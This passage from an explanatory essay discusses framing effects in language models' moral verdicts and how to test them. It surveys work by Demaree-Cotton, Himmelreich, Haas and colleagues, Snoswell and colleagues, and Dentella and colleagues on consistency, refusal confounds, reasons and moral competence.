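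The subtraction gives only a minimum, though, because some people may move against the trend. With 88% and 66%, the share of people who would answer differently in the two orders could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. At the upper end, 34% would say "worse" only in the first order and 12% only in the second. On the other hand, her average may be too high, because published effects tend to be exaggerated and she left out comparisons that showed no significant effect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that their within-subjects study strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

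*Reliable but not home free?* (Andow 2016) points out that Demaree-Cotton's 80% measures consistency, not reliability. Andow's main objection is that a frame can change the strength of an intuition without reversing it. He imagines two people who both think that claiming benefits without a legal entitlement is wrong and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If one holds the first view strongly and the second weakly, and the other the reverse, they will probably design very different benefit systems. A flip rate does not measure these differences in strength. A model that calls an act "clearly wrong" under one wording and "probably not ideal" under another has not flipped, but a user might well act differently on the two answers. Ratings or answer probabilities would reveal the change.

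Demaree-Cotton also considers two objections that she lacked the data on people to settle, but that researchers could settle for a model. One is that everyday questions contain several frames. If three independent frames each had a 20% chance of deciding a verdict, only about half of all verdicts would be decided by none of them (0.8³ = 51%). Researchers can test this on a model by presenting the frames in every combination.

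The other objection is that a 20% average could mean that everyone is occasionally swayed or that a fifth of people always are. Similarly, a model's verdicts could flip occasionally on every dilemma or nearly every time on a fifth of them. In the second case, a developer could find the unstable dilemmas and train the model to say that it is unsure about them.

Philosophers also might not rely on every intuition they have. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini cites John Rawls's distinction between mere reactions and "considered judgments", which are, among other things, confident and stable over time. She argues that the framing studies of philosophers may have recorded fleeting or uncertain reactions. A researcher could likewise accept only the model verdicts that survive repetition and rewording. These would be consistent by definition, so the informative number would be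 the share that survived. Rini grants that philosophers would have a problem if they could not tell which of their own judgments were considered. The equivalent test for a model is whether its stated confidence predicts which verdicts survive.

### Five readings of a flip

Suppose that two versions of a dilemma really are equivalent and a model still gives them different verdicts. There are at least five possible explanations:

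| Reading | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Answers disagree as often within a wording as between wordings | Repeat each version many times |
| Response format distorts a steady stance | The answer follows a word, letter or position instead of the act | Balance the formats and compare with ratings and free text |
| Stable dispositions conflict | Each frame gives a steady verdict, even when paraphrased | Paraphrase within each frame, then show both frames together |
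| The model constructs an answer on the spot | Small changes scatter the verdicts, with little pattern | Use some wordings to predict the verdicts on others |
| Wording triggers a refusal policy | Refusals rise, while clear answers keep roughly the same balance | Count refusals separately and vary the trigger words |

Noise is the easiest explanation to check, and researchers should rule it out first. If a model gives mixed answers under both wordings, that may be reasonable for a hard dilemma, but a user who sees only a single confident "yes" wouldn't know that the answers vary.

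The response format can explain why a model's verdict flips when the question is reversed or the options swap places. Huang found that ratings, balanced forced answers and free text put dilemmas in much the same order, which suggests that such flips often hide a fairly steady stance. But when two versions of a case use the same format, the format cannot by itself explain a difference between the verdicts.

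Conflict between stable dispositions would be a more interesting cause of inconsistent verdicts. Knobe describes having three intuitions about the disease problem. The certain programme seems right when the text mentions lives saved, the gamble seems right when it mentions deaths, and it seems impossible for the right answer to differ between the two. He can have all three at once, just as an optical illusion persists after one knows it is an illusion. He finds the same structure in the problem of moral luck. A person who does no harm seems to deserve little blame, and one who behaves identically but causes harm seems to deserve a lot, yet the outcome alone does not seem to justify the difference. On this account, a framing effect is an extreme case of stability, because each intuition persists even when the person sees that they cannot all be right.

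A model with such dispositions should give steady verdicts within each frame and extend them to new stories of the same kind. If it is shown both frames together, though, it may simply make its answers match. The conflict would be more likely to appear if the model were asked to rate how strongly each option seems right under each description, and to say whether the ratings ought to differ.

Alternatively, the model may have no standing view and assemble a verdict from whatever stands out in the prompt. People sometimes seem to do this. In the experiments by Landy and colleagues, people who judged two acts separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few. When people judged the acts together, the ranking reversed. Himmelreich calls this view of models "eliminativist" because it denies any underlying disposition, and he says that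 we cannot tell from his trolley data whether it is true.

Trying to predict a model's answers to new wordings would help show whether it has stable dispositions or constructs an answer each time. A researcher could write ten paraphrases of a dilemma in terms of lives saved and ten in terms of deaths. If approval is between 85% and 95% for every paraphrase in the first set and between 20% and 30% for every one in the second, the model probably has two stable, conflicting dispositions. If approval ranges from 20% to 90% in both sets, the frame explains very little, and the model is more likely to be constructing its answers. The boundary is not sharp, since a process that always constructs the same answer from the same cues amounts to a disposition. The main difference is that stable dispositions let a researcher predict the model's answers from fewer regularities.

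Finally, the wording may have changed whether the model answers at all. GPT-4o, for example, evaded requests for advice about a trolley case when the prompt named the case without describing it. Himmelreich argues that such safety behaviour is not evidence of a moral stance. One could object that declining to answer is itself a moral choice, but he replies that GPT-4o often apologised and then discussed the dilemma at length, and that its refusal rate on an identical prompt changed within nine days.

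Counting refusals also requires a judgment. Among 1,000 of GPT-4o's replies, Himmelreich counted 137 refusals when he included only curt ones, and 436 when he included every reply with refusal language. In the earlier data from Pfeffer and colleagues, o1-mini treated Push as a real crisis 28 times and directed the user to mental health resources. A researcher could test whether alarming words trigger a refusal by putting the same words into a harmless question and checking whether the model refuses that too.

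Several causes can contribute to a model's flip rate. Suppose a model flips on 30 of 100 pairs. Repeating identical prompts shows that about 12 flips would occur by chance, balancing the options removes another 9, and in 4 more, one of the two responses was a refusal. In three of the remaining five, the model gives steady verdicts across paraphrases of each frame. Only about three of the 30 flips would then be good evidence of conflicting moral dispositions.

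### If the model has no moral views

Some people would reject even those three, because they deny that a model has moral views that could conflict. Demaree-Cotton's explanation of what is wrong with framing effects lends their case some support. It holds that a person who calls an act wrong is implicitly committed to the same verdict on every equivalent description of that act. If a model produces likely text without being committed to anything, its opposite answers to equivalent descriptions don't conflict in this way.

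Some researchers who want to measure models' moral competence accept part of this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write that language models are not "integrated individuals". They are therefore not surprised that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict how it behaves. Himmelreich adds that attributing ethical commitments to a model presupposes that its responses are stable and that researchers understand its internal workings, and often neither is true.

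If models have no moral beliefs, researchers should stop describing them as hypocritical or conflicted, but they would still have reason to measure how often the models' verdicts flip. A bathroom scale is faulty if its reading depends on which foot steps on first, even though the scale has no beliefs. Similarly, two users who describe the same situation in different words may get opposite advice, and if the question has a right answer, one of them has received bad advice.

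Anyone who denies that models have moral views also cannot cite a model's consistent approval of pulling the lever as evidence that it is a utilitarian or shares most people's values. This inference is doubtful even for people. Himmelreich cites research in which people's approval of such sacrifices was associated with egocentric or even antisocial attitudes, rather than the impartial concern for everyone's good that utilitarianism demands.

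### Verdicts, reasons and competence

Much of the recent debate is about what to test for besides consistency. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., 2026, *Nature*) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. Such a model will face cases that nobody tested, and its past performance is a better guide to how it will handle them if it got the earlier cases right for the right reasons.

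A model may imitate moral reasoning without actually reasoning morally, which the roadmap calls the facsimile problem. If an irrelevant change reliably reverses a verdict in a consistency test, something other than the relevant considerations helped to produce it. But an unchanged verdict doesn't rule out imitation, because the model may have memorised it. Haas and colleagues therefore call for adversarial tests, which try to expose a lack of competence, alongside confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of it. The edit that turned shaming an elder into shaving him would work as an adversarial test, because a model relying on a familiar pattern is likely to miss the change.

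Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to models' verdicts and more to the quality of their reasoning. They surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had actually produced its verdict. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is no agreed right answer to compare a verdict with. Even matching the majority would not ensure that a model's judgments were coherent, because a population's combined judgments can be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent.

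The proposed standard is a reasonable agent, who reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Consistency is one of these four requirements, and 28 of the 69 papers tested it in some form. Testing consistency has the advantage that no one needs to know the right answer.

Testing a model's reasons also involves testing its consistency. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues hold that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same consideration as binding in similar situations, and checking this requires a second case. For example, a model might refuse to approve a lie because "the buyer has a right to know", then approve the same lie when the story calls it "leaving out a detail". The buyer's right has not changed, so the model has failed to apply its own reason. That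 failure is stronger evidence of a problem than the two verdicts alone, and more useful to a developer. If the model instead cites a fact that appears in only one version, the two versions were probably not equivalent.

The survey also describes steerability as desirable, meaning that a user or community can adjust the model's moral outlook within reasonable limits. A model that never changed its verdict would not be steerable. If a user says they follow a particular religious tradition, that is relevant to the advice they want, so researchers should not count a changed answer as a flip.

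### Removing a bias is a moral choice

Making an inconsistent model less biased may not improve its decisions. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) give two reasons in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. First, many human biases are useful in the right context. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate to give the patient hope. Second, removing a bias is not neutral. A self-driving car biased towards inaction stays on course and hits three pedestrians, while a car without that bias might turn and hit one. Choosing the second car means taking a side in a moral dispute. Dentella and colleagues also worry that people will mistake the absence of bias for neutrality and so trust a supposedly unbiased model too much.

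The first reason is convincing for some framing effects but not for response-format biases, since it is hard to think of a situation in which favouring the last option on a list improves moral advice. The second reason applies more widely. Suppose a model approves of an act under one wording and rejects it under another, and half its users choose each wording. A developer could make it consistent by training it always to approve or always to reject. Either change would give half the users a different verdict, and the developer could not use consistency to decide which half. The developer could also make the model consistent by training it to say under both wordings that the case is close, which would often be a more accurate answer to a disputed dilemma.

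### One adviser for millions

People are also inconsistent, even when the wording stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% moved to the opposite side of the scale's midpoint. Few of these changes seem to have been reasoned. A reasoned change should usually last, but people who had changed a rating were more likely to change it in a third round than people who had not. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

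Some models may well be steadier than this. In Huang's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 97.5% of its answers after four weeks, but the study used different questions and response formats, so the figures are not directly comparable. Chatbots and friends are both imperfect, so someone deciding which to consult has good reason to care about such comparisons.

Developers should hold models to a higher standard of consistency than people meet. Suppose that 1,000 people each consult a different friend about a dilemma, and each friend independently has a 14% chance of giving the opposite of their usual verdict. About 140 people will get unusual advice, give or take 11. If they all consult one model through an app that inserts the same badly worded instructions, the wording could reverse the verdict for all 1,000. Human errors can also be correlated, because a newspaper headline can frame an issue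 for millions of readers. But a developer can test thousands of wordings before releasing a model and correct the problems it finds, which nobody can do with a friend, so it seems fair to expect more consistency from the model.

A perfectly consistent model would create a different problem by giving everyone the same verdict on disputed questions. Himmelreich worries about a utilitarian default reaching users who are inclined to defer to it. Dentella and colleagues note that what counts as good judgment varies with age, culture and circumstances, yet companies deploy models almost worldwide. Haas and colleagues say that AI deployed globally needs a new standard because of moral pluralism.

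The right target may therefore depend on the question. If an act is clearly wrong, a model should say so however the question is worded. On a dilemma that divides reasonable people, giving every user the same main considerations and acknowledging that the case is close matters more than giving everyone the same verdict. A test that records only "yes" or "no" cannot show whether a model does this.
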